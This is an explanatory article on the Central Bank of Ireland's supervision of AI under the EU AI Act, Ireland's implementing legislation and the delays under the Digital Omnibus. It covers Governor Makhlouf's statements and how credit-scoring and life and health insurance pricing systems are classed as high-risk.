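# Gabriel Makhlouf on the Central Bank of Ireland's supervisory role under the EU AI Act

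## The EU AI Act, the Central Bank of Ireland and its Governor

Gabriel Makhlouf is the Governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, which enforces the European Union's AI Act in Irish financial services. He took office on 1 September 2019, after eight years leading the New Zealand Treasury, and began a second seven-year term on 1 September 2026. He is the first Governor to be reappointed since John Hurley in 2009, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank governor Makhlouf to be reappointed for second term* (2026). His office also makes him chair of the Central Bank Commission, the bank's governing board, and a member of the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, according to the Government of Ireland's *Government nominates Gabriel Makhlouf for re-appointment as Governor of the Central Bank*.

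The Central Bank is Ireland's financial regulator as well as its central bank. It authorises and supervises banks, insurers, investment firms and funds, payment and electronic-money firms and credit unions, and oversees how they treat their customers. Since 2014, however, the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. In Ireland these include AIB and Bank of Ireland, and Central Bank staff work on the joint teams that examine them. National authorities kept responsibility for consumer protection. The AI Act also leaves the supervision of AI in finance to national authorities, so the Central Bank supervises the use of AI even at banks whose capital and lending the ECB oversees.

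The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its rules started to apply later. As an EU regulation, it binds firms in every member state directly, so Ireland did not have to pass a law repeating its contents. It still had to appoint authorities, give them powers and set penalties, which took until July 2026.

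### What the AI Act regulates

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. This covers a great deal of software, but the Act attaches duties to particular uses, and most systems are used in ways that carry none. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ministers Burke and Smyth welcome government approval of roadmap* (2025) divides the regulated systems into four parts.

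The AI Act bans some practices outright. Article 5 originally listed eight, including social scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment, untargeted scraping of facial images, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education. Another of the eight, exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, is clearly relevant to selling credit.

High-risk AI systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. Some are safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts (Annex I of the Act). The others are used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services. Annex III includes the financial uses, chiefly credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Lawyers often call Annex III systems "stand-alone" because they are not parts of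 a regulated product.

The Act imposes transparency duties on a further group of systems that carry lesser risks. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated images, audio and text as artificial. A bank's customer-service assistant would normally fall into this group, not the high-risk class.

The fourth part covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their products. The duties fall on the model's developer, and the European Commission enforces them itself. A bank that only uses such a model does not take on those duties.

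One light duty applies across these groups. Article 4 originally required every provider and deployer of AI to ensure that its staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills to use the systems and understand their risks. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

The AI Act assigns duties according to a few defined roles. If a software company builds a model that scores loan applicants and sells it under its own name to a Dublin bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The bank is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in the course of business. If the bank had built the model in-house, it would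 be both provider and deployer, because supplying a system for one's own use also counts as putting it into service.

A competent authority is a national body that applies the AI Act, and there are two kinds. Notifying authorities appoint and monitor the organisations that certify AI systems. Market surveillance authorities check systems on the market or in use, and act against those that break the rules. The Central Bank is the market surveillance authority for the Dublin bank's use of its scoring model. The term comes from EU product-safety law, and "market" here means the market for AI systems, not trading in shares or bonds.

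### The Irish arrangements

Ireland chose its AI Act regulators well before it gave them powers. On 4 March 2025 the government accepted a recommendation from Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, to adopt a "distributed model", in which each existing regulator enforces the Act in its own field, rather than create a single new regulator. The government named eight bodies that day, including the Central Bank. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, argued that firms would find it easier to comply if they dealt with regulators they already knew. In finance, the government was mostly following the Act's default. Article 74(6) makes the authority that already supervises financial institutions responsible for policing the high-risk systems those institutions market or use, and a member state needs a reason to choose another body.

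Burke signed the legal designation on 25 July 2025, eight days before the EU deadline for designating authorities. The Irish Statute Book's *S.I. No. 366/2025* (2025) makes the Central Bank the market surveillance authority "for the purposes of Article 74(6)". The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced the designations on 16 September, and accounts of the Irish system often mistakenly date them to that month. The department's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025) listed fifteen competent authorities, seven more than in March, and counted Ireland among the first six member states to reach that stage.

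The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that member states also had to adopt national laws on penalties by 2 August 2025. Ireland missed that deadline and had published only an outline of its law, known as a general scheme, by February 2026. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) gives the Central Bank a separate chapter as the authority for regulated financial services.

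The government then approved the Bill for publication on 17 June 2026, and the Dáil, the lower house, passed it on 30 June, according to the Chartered Governance Institute (2026). The law firm Matheson, in *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed into Law* (2026), found it somewhat unusual that both houses passed the text without amendment. President Catherine Connolly signed the Bill on 21 July (President of Ireland, *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, 2026), so its provisions for the Central Bank became law as they stood in June.

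The result is the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (the 2026 Act), passed by the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. It deals with enforcement and creates no new duties for banks or insurers beyond those in the AI Act. The other regulators use its general enforcement chapters, but Part 8 exempts the Central Bank from these and has it use its existing powers under the Central Bank Act 1942.

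The 2026 Act came into operation on 31 July 2026, the date the minister set in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *SI No 403 of 2026 Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement)* (2026). The order did not commence two paragraphs, which concern the media regulator and the Data Protection Commission and do not affect the Central Bank. A companion order, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *SI No 404 of 2026 Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), established the AI Office of Ireland on the same day.

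The AI Office of Ireland, legally named Oifig IS na hÉireann, is an independent statutory body. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council. Section 9 of the 2026 Act tasks the Office with coordinating the competent authorities, helping them share information and expertise, supporting joint investigations, and promoting AI innovation and literacy. The section lists no power to direct or overrule the Central Bank. Some lawyers describe the Office as Ireland's AI regulator, which is wrong, or at least unhelpful, for a bank, because a bank with a question about its scoring model still deals with its financial supervisor.

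The legal framework was not quite complete at that point. In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), ministers promised further legislation in the autumn, partly to reflect changes the EU had just made to the AI Act.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Those changes came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules it postponed for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page reproduces the original text, which set the start date at 2 August 2026.

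| Rules | Original start | Start as the law now stands |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with a grace period to 2 December 2026 for some existing systems |
| Two new prohibitions, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
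| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III), including credit and insurance | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The current dates are in the amended Articles 111 and 113, in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Summaries are sometimes less precise. For example, McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) describes the duty to mark AI-generated content as postponed to 2 December 2026, but the regulation gives the extra four months only to providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. Anyone launching a new system after that date had to comply from the start.

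National enforcement of the prohibitions and the transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, two days after the Irish powers came into operation. By then the prohibitions had applied to Irish firms for eighteen months, and for nearly all of that time no Irish authority could fine anyone under the AI Act for breaking them.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give two main reasons for delaying the rules on high-risk systems. The technical standards that providers were supposed to follow to comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for governance and for certifying systems. Ireland is an example of the second, since its 2026 Act became law only twelve days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone systems. It changes little of what a lender or insurer will eventually have to do, and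 the National Law Review (2026) warned firms against reading it as a general pause.

The Omnibus also changed how supervision is divided between the EU and national authorities. It gave the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and separate from the Irish body of almost the same name, sole charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The typical case is a general assistant that a large AI company runs on its own model. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) makes an exception for systems that financial institutions provide, insofar as these fall under Article 74(6). If an Irish bank trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit tool on it, the Central Bank would still supervise the tool. If a bank buys an assistant from an AI company, the AI Office supervises the company as provider but does not take over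 the bank's duties as deployer.

For lenders and insurers, the amended Article 111 may matter as much as the new date. High-risk systems already on the market or in service when the rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and the prohibitions apply to old and new systems alike.) A credit-scoring model that a bank puts into service in November 2027 and leaves unchanged can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules, but the same model would be covered if the bank put it into service a month later. By moving the start date, the Omnibus gave firms sixteen more months to add systems to the exempt group. The number of these systems that eventually come under the rules will depend on how often banks and insurers redesign them and how much change the authorities count as significant.

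## What Makhlouf has said about AI in financial services

Makhlouf has named the AI Act in his annual letters to the Minister for Finance, which set out the Central Bank's regulatory priorities, but he has said much less about it in public. In five speeches on innovation, regulation and the economy between November 2024 and June 2026, he mentioned AI in four and the Act in none. His remarks on AI were usually a sentence or two, and he did not discuss credit scoring or insurance pricing. He did give general views on technology and the amount of regulation that are relevant to how he is likely to supervise AI. In October 2026, he spoke about what bank directors should know about AI.

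### The letters and speeches

*Financial Regulation Priorities 2024*, Makhlouf's letter of 23 January 2024 to the then minister, Michael McGrath, lists seven priorities. The last is to develop policy and supervisory expectations on the use of AI in financial services, including preparing for the Act, which entered into force six months later.

His letter of 12 February 2025 again included preparing for the Act, along with further engagement on the use of AI in finance, according to the summary on Mondaq (2025). (He had sent a separate letter on economic resilience a week earlier. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Correspondence with Department of Finance* page lists both.)

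The third letter, of 29 January 2026, went to Simon Harris, the Tánaiste (deputy prime minister) and Minister for Finance. By then the Central Bank was already a designated authority and had moved on from preparation. *Central Bank 2026 Regulatory and Supervisory Outlook Report* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, describes the bank's task as supporting the government in implementing the parts of the Act within the bank's remit, while developing its understanding of AI and its expectations of firms. The Central Bank of Ireland's press release about the letter, *Building economic resilience is not optional* (2026), mentions a continued focus on AI but not the Act.

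Makhlouf's speeches are vaguer. At the Singapore Fintech Festival on 8 November 2024, Makhlouf (2024) said the Central Bank would strengthen its capabilities in AI and tokenisation (recording assets as digital tokens) because he thought these were likely to be the next big technological development in finance. He also named two EU laws as priorities for 2025, one on digital resilience and one on crypto-assets. He did not name the AI Act, which had entered into force three months earlier.

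In his *Remarks* (2025) to the British Irish Chamber of Commerce on 2 October 2025, Makhlouf said that AI offered many opportunities but could also pose many risks without adequate management. The government had announced the Central Bank's role under the Act about two weeks earlier, but he did not mention it. That November, in *Better Rules, Better Outcomes* (2025), he gave his fullest account of how he thinks about regulation. He mentioned AI once, as one of the changes that make clear and trusted regulation more necessary.

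In *Reinforcing Resilience, Responding to Change* (2026), a speech to EU ambassadors in Dublin on 10 February, Makhlouf said the rapid advance of AI was one of several developments, including the pandemic and the return of war to Europe, that had been unthinkable a decade earlier. He did not mention AI or the Act in *Opening remarks by Governor Gabriel Makhlouf at 10th Annual Macroprudential Conference* (2026), delivered on 22 June, five days after the government approved the Irish Bill for publication.

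Little can be inferred from these omissions, because Makhlouf was speaking to fintech companies, business people, diplomats and researchers, and the AI Act is one of many laws the Central Bank applies. Still, he does not appear to have given a speech about the Act. The Central Bank's *Speeches and publications* page lists sixteen speeches on innovation between May 2023 and February 2025. Makhlouf gave three, none about the Act, and his deputy governors gave ten.

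The preface to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Regulatory & Supervisory Outlook* (2025) names the AI Act among the developments that will shape 2025 and beyond, but it is unsigned, so the words are the institution's rather than Makhlouf's. He signed the foreword to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Regulatory & Supervisory Outlook* (2026), where he calls firms' response to technological change a key priority without naming AI or the Act.

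Warnings about the high share prices of AI companies concern financial stability rather than how banks and insurers use AI. The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats* (2026) attributes one such warning to the Central Bank as an institution. Makhlouf spoke of "stretched valuations" in November 2025 but did not link them to AI companies.

### Technological change as a supervisory priority

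Makhlouf has repeated this claim more than any other. He made it in the 2026 foreword, the speech to the ambassadors, and a blog post about the bank's annual report (Makhlouf, in *The Central Bank's 2025 Annual Report & Annual Performance Statement*).

Makhlouf's argument starts from the pace of change. In Singapore he said that change in the economy and the financial system had been accelerating since the financial crisis, and that in many ways it felt like just the beginning. In June 2026 he said this matters to regulators because new technologies can change behaviour faster than a regulator's data, models or rules can adapt. A supervisor who waits for harm to show up in the data will therefore act too late, so supervisors have to learn about a technology while firms are still adopting it.

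The best evidence he has given for this comes from payments, a technology-driven part of the industry. He told the Singapore audience that the number of payment firms authorised in Ireland grew more than fourfold between 2018 and 2022. In his January 2024 letter, Makhlouf reported significant control weaknesses at payment and electronic-money firms, whose growth and ambition had outpaced their governance and risk management. Supervisors had to deal with the results. But neither this case nor his other examples in Singapore, which included digital wallets from big technology companies, open banking and crypto products, involved AI, so he is relying on an analogy when he extends the argument to it.

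This claim is also in some tension with another he makes in the same speeches, that the basics of good governance, good risk management and acting in customers' interests stay the same however novel a technology is. If they do, a supervisor could apply them to an AI model as to anything else a bank uses, and it is unclear why technology needs to be a priority of its own.

Makhlouf came closest to answering this in October 2025, when he presented adapting to change and sticking to the fundamentals as parts of one response. On this view, the standards stay fixed, but the supervisor's knowledge has to change. A bank that rejects a borrower has the same duty to treat her fairly whether it used a loan officer or a model to decide, but checking whether it met that duty takes different skills. This answer seems reasonable, and it fits his promise to build up the Central Bank's AI capabilities.

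It is harder to tell how much the priority amounts to in practice. The 2025 letter contains thirteen priorities by Mondaq's count, so being one of them is weak evidence of commitment. In the five speeches, Makhlouf gave no figures for staff or spending on AI. The practical measure he mentions most is the Innovation Sandbox Programme, in which the Central Bank works with innovative firms on a chosen theme. The first theme was financial crime and the second was payments, and neither was specifically about AI, though firms may well use it in both areas.

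### What directors should know about AI

Makhlouf made his most specific remarks on AI at a book launch in Dublin on 8 October 2026. The book, *The Evolution of Bank Governance in the EU*, examines the Capital Requirements Directive, one of the main EU laws on banks, and covers subjects including AI risk management and directors' duties. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI* reported his remarks without quoting him directly, so his exact emphasis is uncertain. He announced no change of policy.

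According to EconoTimes, Makhlouf said that directors need enough expertise to judge what AI can offer and where it may fall short, and that they should keep responsibility for decisions clear. He said boards should be prepared to challenge the direction management is taking. Directors can hardly challenge a plan to rely on a system if they do not know its limits. He also argued that clearly defined roles help people to accept responsibility for decisions and to raise concerns. Without them, a lending team could easily blame the data team for a fault in a scoring model, and the data team could blame the supplier. Makhlouf also named dependence on outside providers as a concern for boards, and this applies to any bank that buys its AI systems.

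He was speaking about bank governance, not the AI Act, which places its duties on the firm as provider or deployer. The idea that a particular senior person should answer for a particular part of the business comes from Ireland's Individual Accountability Framework, rules for financial firms that Makhlouf has been putting in place since before the Act existed.

A sceptic could reply that no amount of training will let a director understand how a complex model works. The Central Bank of Ireland warned in its 2025 report that advanced AI compounds existing "black box" concerns about how models work. Directors may have to answer for decisions that nobody in their bank can explain. If their bank bought the system, the people who understand it best work for another company.

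Makhlouf has no recorded reply to this objection, but the standard he reportedly set is fairly modest. A director has to know where a system may fail, which is possible without knowing how it works inside. A board can ask how often a model wrongly rejected applicants last year and which kinds of applicant it got wrong, and can refuse to use the model if nobody can answer. The objection is stronger against the demand for clear responsibility, since a named person may have very little control over a system that a supplier maintains and updates.

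Major industry groups have already objected to the general rules on individual accountability, claiming that parts of the framework were unworkable and would harm Ireland's competitiveness, according to the Business Post's *Central Bank to delay parts of new accountability rules after industry backlash*. Makhlouf responded by deferring some of the rules for twelve months, but he kept the principle. His February 2025 letter still included extending the regime for senior executives to non-executive directors, the board members who are not part of management, and in November 2025 he confirmed that the Central Bank would review that regime in 2027. If he treats similar complaints about AI the same way, firms can hope for more time but probably not for weaker individual accountability.

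### Simpler rules, and the AI Act as an extra layer

At the book launch, Makhlouf also called for clearer regulation and fewer overlapping requirements. He had made the case at length in *Better Rules, Better Outcomes*, which argues that a strong regulatory system depends on the quality of its rules, how well the regulator applies them and the confidence they inspire, not on how many there are. He considered detail justified when it adds resilience, clarity or fairness, but not when it only adds friction or confusion. But he did not think "one-page rules" could govern a financial system as large and interconnected as Ireland's.

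As examples, Makhlouf said the Central Bank would check more than fifty domestic insurance instruments for gaps and overlaps with the reformed Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers. It would also retire or revise its guidance on money laundering once a new EU regulation took over, and review its corporate governance requirements in 2026. In June 2026 it published proposals for evaluating its own policies. In November 2026 Makhlouf announced a plan to cut by 60% the number of roles for which firms need the regulator's approval before appointing someone, as The Irish Times reported in *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026). An external review had found that Ireland's list of these roles was significantly longer than those of other jurisdictions.

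Makhlouf said in November 2025 that it would be wrong to mistake better policy-making for weaker regulation, and that the Central Bank would not lower its standards or dial back its supervision. He reasoned that the new accountability rules allowed the bank to reduce the paperwork around appointments while keeping responsibility clear. The Central Bank of Ireland (2025) had said earlier that year that simplification could not compromise financial stability, resilience or consumer protection. A 60% cut is much larger than the changes he was defending at the time, so it will test his assurance.

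Makhlouf told the ambassadors in February 2026 that he welcomed simplification, but that "we should not pretend that reducing rules alone" would deliver the productivity gains Europe needs. He thought it more important to close Europe's innovation gap, remove barriers inside the single market and speed up decarbonisation. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that the single market barriers were equivalent to a 45% tariff on goods and a 110% tariff on services.

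These figures support his point less clearly than they seem to, because many of the barriers to selling a service in another member state are themselves national rules. Removing them partly means having fewer rules, or at least fewer different ones. His claim is stronger if "reducing rules" means cutting what each regulator requires of its own firms, which is probably what he meant.

The difficulty is greater with AI, because in the same speech he said that raising productivity would inevitably require much greater development and adoption of technology. If the cost of complying with the AI Act leads a bank to put off using AI, the Act is holding back the adoption he wants. The closest he has come to addressing this is his general view, from October 2025, that regulation enables innovation and competition. That may be true of AI if customers are more willing to accept automated decisions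 when they know that someone supervises them, but he offered no evidence either way.

Firms can also use Makhlouf's own argument for fewer overlapping requirements against the Act. Banks and insurers already answer to the Central Bank for their governance, IT resilience and treatment of customers, and from December 2027 the Act will add requirements for high-risk systems. These new requirements seem to increase the overlap he wants to reduce.

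Makhlouf has not responded to this objection as it applies to the AI Act. In a November 2025 speech, he said more generally that the Central Bank would introduce new rules if the risks changed, provided that each measure was well designed, well justified and well understood. He cannot rewrite the Act, but he has more control over how the Central Bank applies it. In the same speech, he said that under the Central Bank's integrated approach to supervision, firms "hear one voice from us". If that extends to the AI Act, a bank would deal with one supervisor about its model but would still have to follow two sets of rules.

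Other countries' authorities may interpret the Act differently, which would matter to a firm that uses the same model across Europe. In May 2026, Makhlouf said of supervision in general that convergence in outcomes is what counts, in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Makhlouf calls for genuine single market in goods, services and capital*. In February, he had said that who supervises what is a secondary question.

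Only the Central Bank as an institution, not Makhlouf himself, has replied directly to the complaint that the Act adds an extra layer of regulation. In its 2026 report, the Bank argues that many AI risks are not new, that existing rules already cover them, and that the Act is, in William Fry's summary, a "targeted addition". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the Act creates a second complete rulebook for banks. But the objectors also believe that existing rules cover most of the risks, so they will want to know what the addition is for. That depends on what the Act requires for credit scoring and insurance pricing beyond existing financial law.

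## Credit scoring and insurance pricing as high-risk uses

The AI Act lists two uses of AI in finance as high-risk, both in point 5 of Annex III, which concerns access to essential services. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(c), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed credit scoring but no insurance uses. Life and health insurance were added during the negotiations.

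The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, give the most detailed reading of these two lines. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in their general part that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission's draft limits high-risk credit uses to those involving essential services. These include mortgages, ordinary loans, overdrafts and bank accounts, but not premium credit cards, travel loans or borrowing to trade shares. Point 5(b) does not contain this limit, which the Commission takes from the heading of point 5 and the recitals. A provider that wants to rely on the limit has to show that its system is solely for non-essential services.

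The draft covers more insurance than the words "life and health" suggest, including accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions, and the life policies that pay off a mortgage if the borrower dies. A home buyer could therefore be subject to two high-risk systems, one deciding on the loan and one pricing the life policy. The draft excludes systems that handle health insurance claims, even though a rejected claim may hurt a customer more than a high premium.

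### Why these uses are on the list

The first reason is exclusion. Someone who cannot get credit may be unable to buy a home, and many landlords, phone companies and electricity suppliers also use credit scores.

Recital 58 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, for example by ethnic origin, disability or age, or create new ones. This can happen without anyone intending it. A model may not be given an applicant's ethnicity but still use her address, and if people from one minority are concentrated in a few districts, her address partly indicates her ethnicity.

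A rejected applicant will also struggle to prove unfair treatment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect, and that existing law is insufficient. A bank that uses one model applies the same mistake to every applicant, whereas loan officers, who can also be biased and opaque, have different biases.

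### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts systems that appear on the list but pose no significant risk of harm. The test is less open-ended than it sounds. In its draft guidelines the European Commission treats four conditions as exhaustive, and a system needs to meet only one of them:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
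- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- it prepares the ground for an assessment that comes later.

Software that translates a foreign bank statement or turns a payslip into a table would probably qualify, but software that ranks applications or recommends a refusal would not. The provider makes this assessment itself.

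A credit-scoring system cannot qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), because the same article provides that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her economic situation, health or reliability. That fairly describes both credit scoring and pricing a life policy for an individual. The exclusion makes sense because the exemption is for software that does the paperwork around a judgement, and profiling is itself a judgement about the person.

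The Commission considers a bank's credit scoring system high-risk even if a loan officer approves every decision. Human involvement does not change the system's purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Five cases at the boundary

A model that scores mortgage applicants on their income and payment record is high-risk, and the draft guidelines use it as an example. It remains high-risk even if the bank also uses it to calculate how much capital it must hold. Recital 58 says that capital models should not count as high-risk, but the Commission applies this only to models that do not also score individuals. This limit matters to banks because, under banking law, those that calculate capital with their own models are expected to use the results in everyday lending too. If a bank keeps two separate systems, only the scoring system is high-risk, even when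 it uses the capital model's output.

A credit-scoring system that assesses only companies, from their balance sheets and accounts, is outside the high-risk list. The draft also excludes assessments of an owner who personally backs her company's loan, on the grounds that the company is the main beneficiary. This is hard to reconcile with point 5(b), which depends on whose creditworthiness the system evaluates and does not mention who benefits. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but says that a system using only their business data does not evaluate a natural person. Business and personal data will be difficult to separate for a farmer whose household and farm share a bank account.

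A tool that looks for forged payslips or altered identity documents is not on the high-risk list if its main purpose is to detect fraud, even if the bank later uses its output in the credit decision. Point 5(c) has no equivalent exception, so a life insurer's pricing system stays high-risk even if it has a fraud-detection feature, though a separate fraud tool would not be high-risk. The fraud exception does not cover anti-money-laundering systems, but these are not on the list unless they also help to assess creditworthiness.

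The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include motor or home insurance pricing, however sophisticated the model. Existing financial rules do cover it. Since July 2022, the Central Bank has banned "price walking" in private motor and home insurance. Price walking means charging loyal customers more at each renewal because they are unlikely to shop around. An insurer can still offer a discount to new customers, but it cannot charge someone at a second or later renewal more than it would charge an equivalent customer renewing for the first time. A machine-learning model that predicts which customers will stay is well suited to price walking, but the ban applies whether the insurer uses such a model or a spreadsheet.

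Many lenders use scorecards that add up points for income, years in a job and past arrears. If experts chose the points by hand, the scorecard is probably not an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system that infers how to produce its output. More often, a lender derives the points from past loans using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition suggest that some simple models of this kind fall outside it, and Burning Cost (2026), an insurance-pricing blog, takes a similar view. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, is more cautious, saying that questions of scope may still arise when firms combine statistical techniques with automated inference or decision-making, and that the uncertainty pushes institutions towards conservative assumptions. If a scorecard is not an AI system, the Act places no duties on the lender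 for using it, even to refuse mortgages. This gives lenders a reason to keep their models simple, which may help if the worry is opacity.

### One bank and its supplier

Suppose a software company sells a mortgage-scoring model to a Dublin bank, which starts using it in 2028, after the postponed rules have begun to apply. As the provider, the company has to do most of the work of complying with them.

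The company must run a risk management process for as long as the model is on the market, identifying how the model could harm applicants' rights and testing whether its safeguards work. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must check them for biases. If the data come mainly from salaried employees, for instance, it should find out how the model treats the self-employed. The company must also write technical documentation, design the model to log its operation automatically, and give the bank instructions that state the model's accuracy and limits. The design must allow a person to understand the output well enough to disregard it.

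The company then checks its own compliance. The Act does not require an outside body to certify credit or insurance systems, so the documentation will be much of the evidence a supervisor has. A company that follows harmonised standards, the official technical standards for the Act, would be presumed to comply. However, only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated that month.

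As the deployer, the bank must use the model according to its instructions and assign trained people with real authority to oversee it. Where the bank controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the model's performance, report serious problems, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. An applicant who is significantly affected by the decision can ask the bank to explain the model's role in it. The bank will need information from its supplier to answer, and it would be wise to secure that in the contract.

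Before first using the model, the bank must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27. It must describe how and how often it will use the model, which groups of people the model may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the model, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and private firms providing public services, but it expressly includes deployers of the credit and insurance systems in point 5.

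The Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026 and opened it for comment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to their market surveillance authority. The Dublin bank would send its results to the Central Bank, which would have an account of the expected harms before any applicant complained.

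A bank that deploys an AI system also becomes its provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or uses it to score borrowers when it was sold for another purpose. A lending team could do this without realising it by asking a general-purpose chatbot to grade mortgage applicants.

The Act does make some allowance for the rules that banks already follow.

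| The bank's duty as deployer | Do existing financial rules satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Monitor the model's performance | Yes, if the bank complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law |
| Keep the logs | Mostly; the bank keeps them with the records that financial law already requires |
| Put trained people in charge of oversight | No, though existing model-risk staff may be suitable |
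| Check the input data | No, though existing data controls will help |
| Tell applicants about the system | No |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | No, though the bank can build on its data protection assessment |

If the bank had built the model itself, its governance rules would also satisfy most of its duty as a provider to have a quality management system. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents, which are arguably the parts that matter most to applicants.

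The Commission's draft also states that the definition of a material change in the rules on capital models will be relevant to deciding which design changes end the exemption for credit-scoring models already in use when the rules start. Banks already classify model changes under those rules, so they would at least not need a second way of deciding what counts as a big change.

### Duplication or too narrow a list?

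Banks and insurers complain that the Act duplicates rules they already follow. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks were glad its rules on high-risk systems had been postponed. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervisors, tested part of this complaint by comparing the Act with banking and payments law. In November 2025 it reported no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. A few days later the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance that favoured applying the rules without unnecessary burdens.

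Despite the EBA's finding, banks may still have to do similar work twice, because two laws can be consistent and still overlap. Makhlouf has said he wants to reduce this kind of overlap. Hogan Lovells also warn that complying with banking supervision does not automatically mean complying with the Act.

The industry's case that existing law is enough is strongest on explanations. Under the GDPR, people already have rights against decisions made solely by automated means, and in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The case is weaker on discrimination. Capital rules are meant to ensure that a model predicts losses well, but a model can do that while treating one group unfairly. Equality law already prohibits discrimination in lending, but enforcement mostly depends on victims suspecting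 it and complaining. The Act requires the supplier to look for bias, and the bank to consider who might be harmed, before anyone is refused credit, which seems to be its main addition to existing law.

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, made the opposite objection, criticising the original proposal for concentrating on a small class of high-risk uses. The final list still has some strange gaps. It excludes an AI tool that only sets the interest rate on a loan, even if the tool uses the borrower's credit score and sets a ruinous rate, but includes a single system that both scores borrowers and prices loans.

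The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* in August 2025. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* notes that the opinion is addressed to national authorities such as the Central Bank and deals with insurance systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. These include systems for pricing motor insurance. The opinion covers many of the same topics as the high-risk rules, including fairness, data, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight, but EIOPA expects insurers to do only what is proportionate to the risk.

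EIOPA's opinion interprets existing insurance law and creates no new rules, as DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) points out. So a motor insurer has no duty under Article 27 to assess how its pricing model affects fundamental rights, and a driver cannot use the Act's right to an explanation. The price-walking ban is much firmer, but it covers one practice that the regulator had already found. It would not stop a model from overcharging people for another reason that nobody had noticed.

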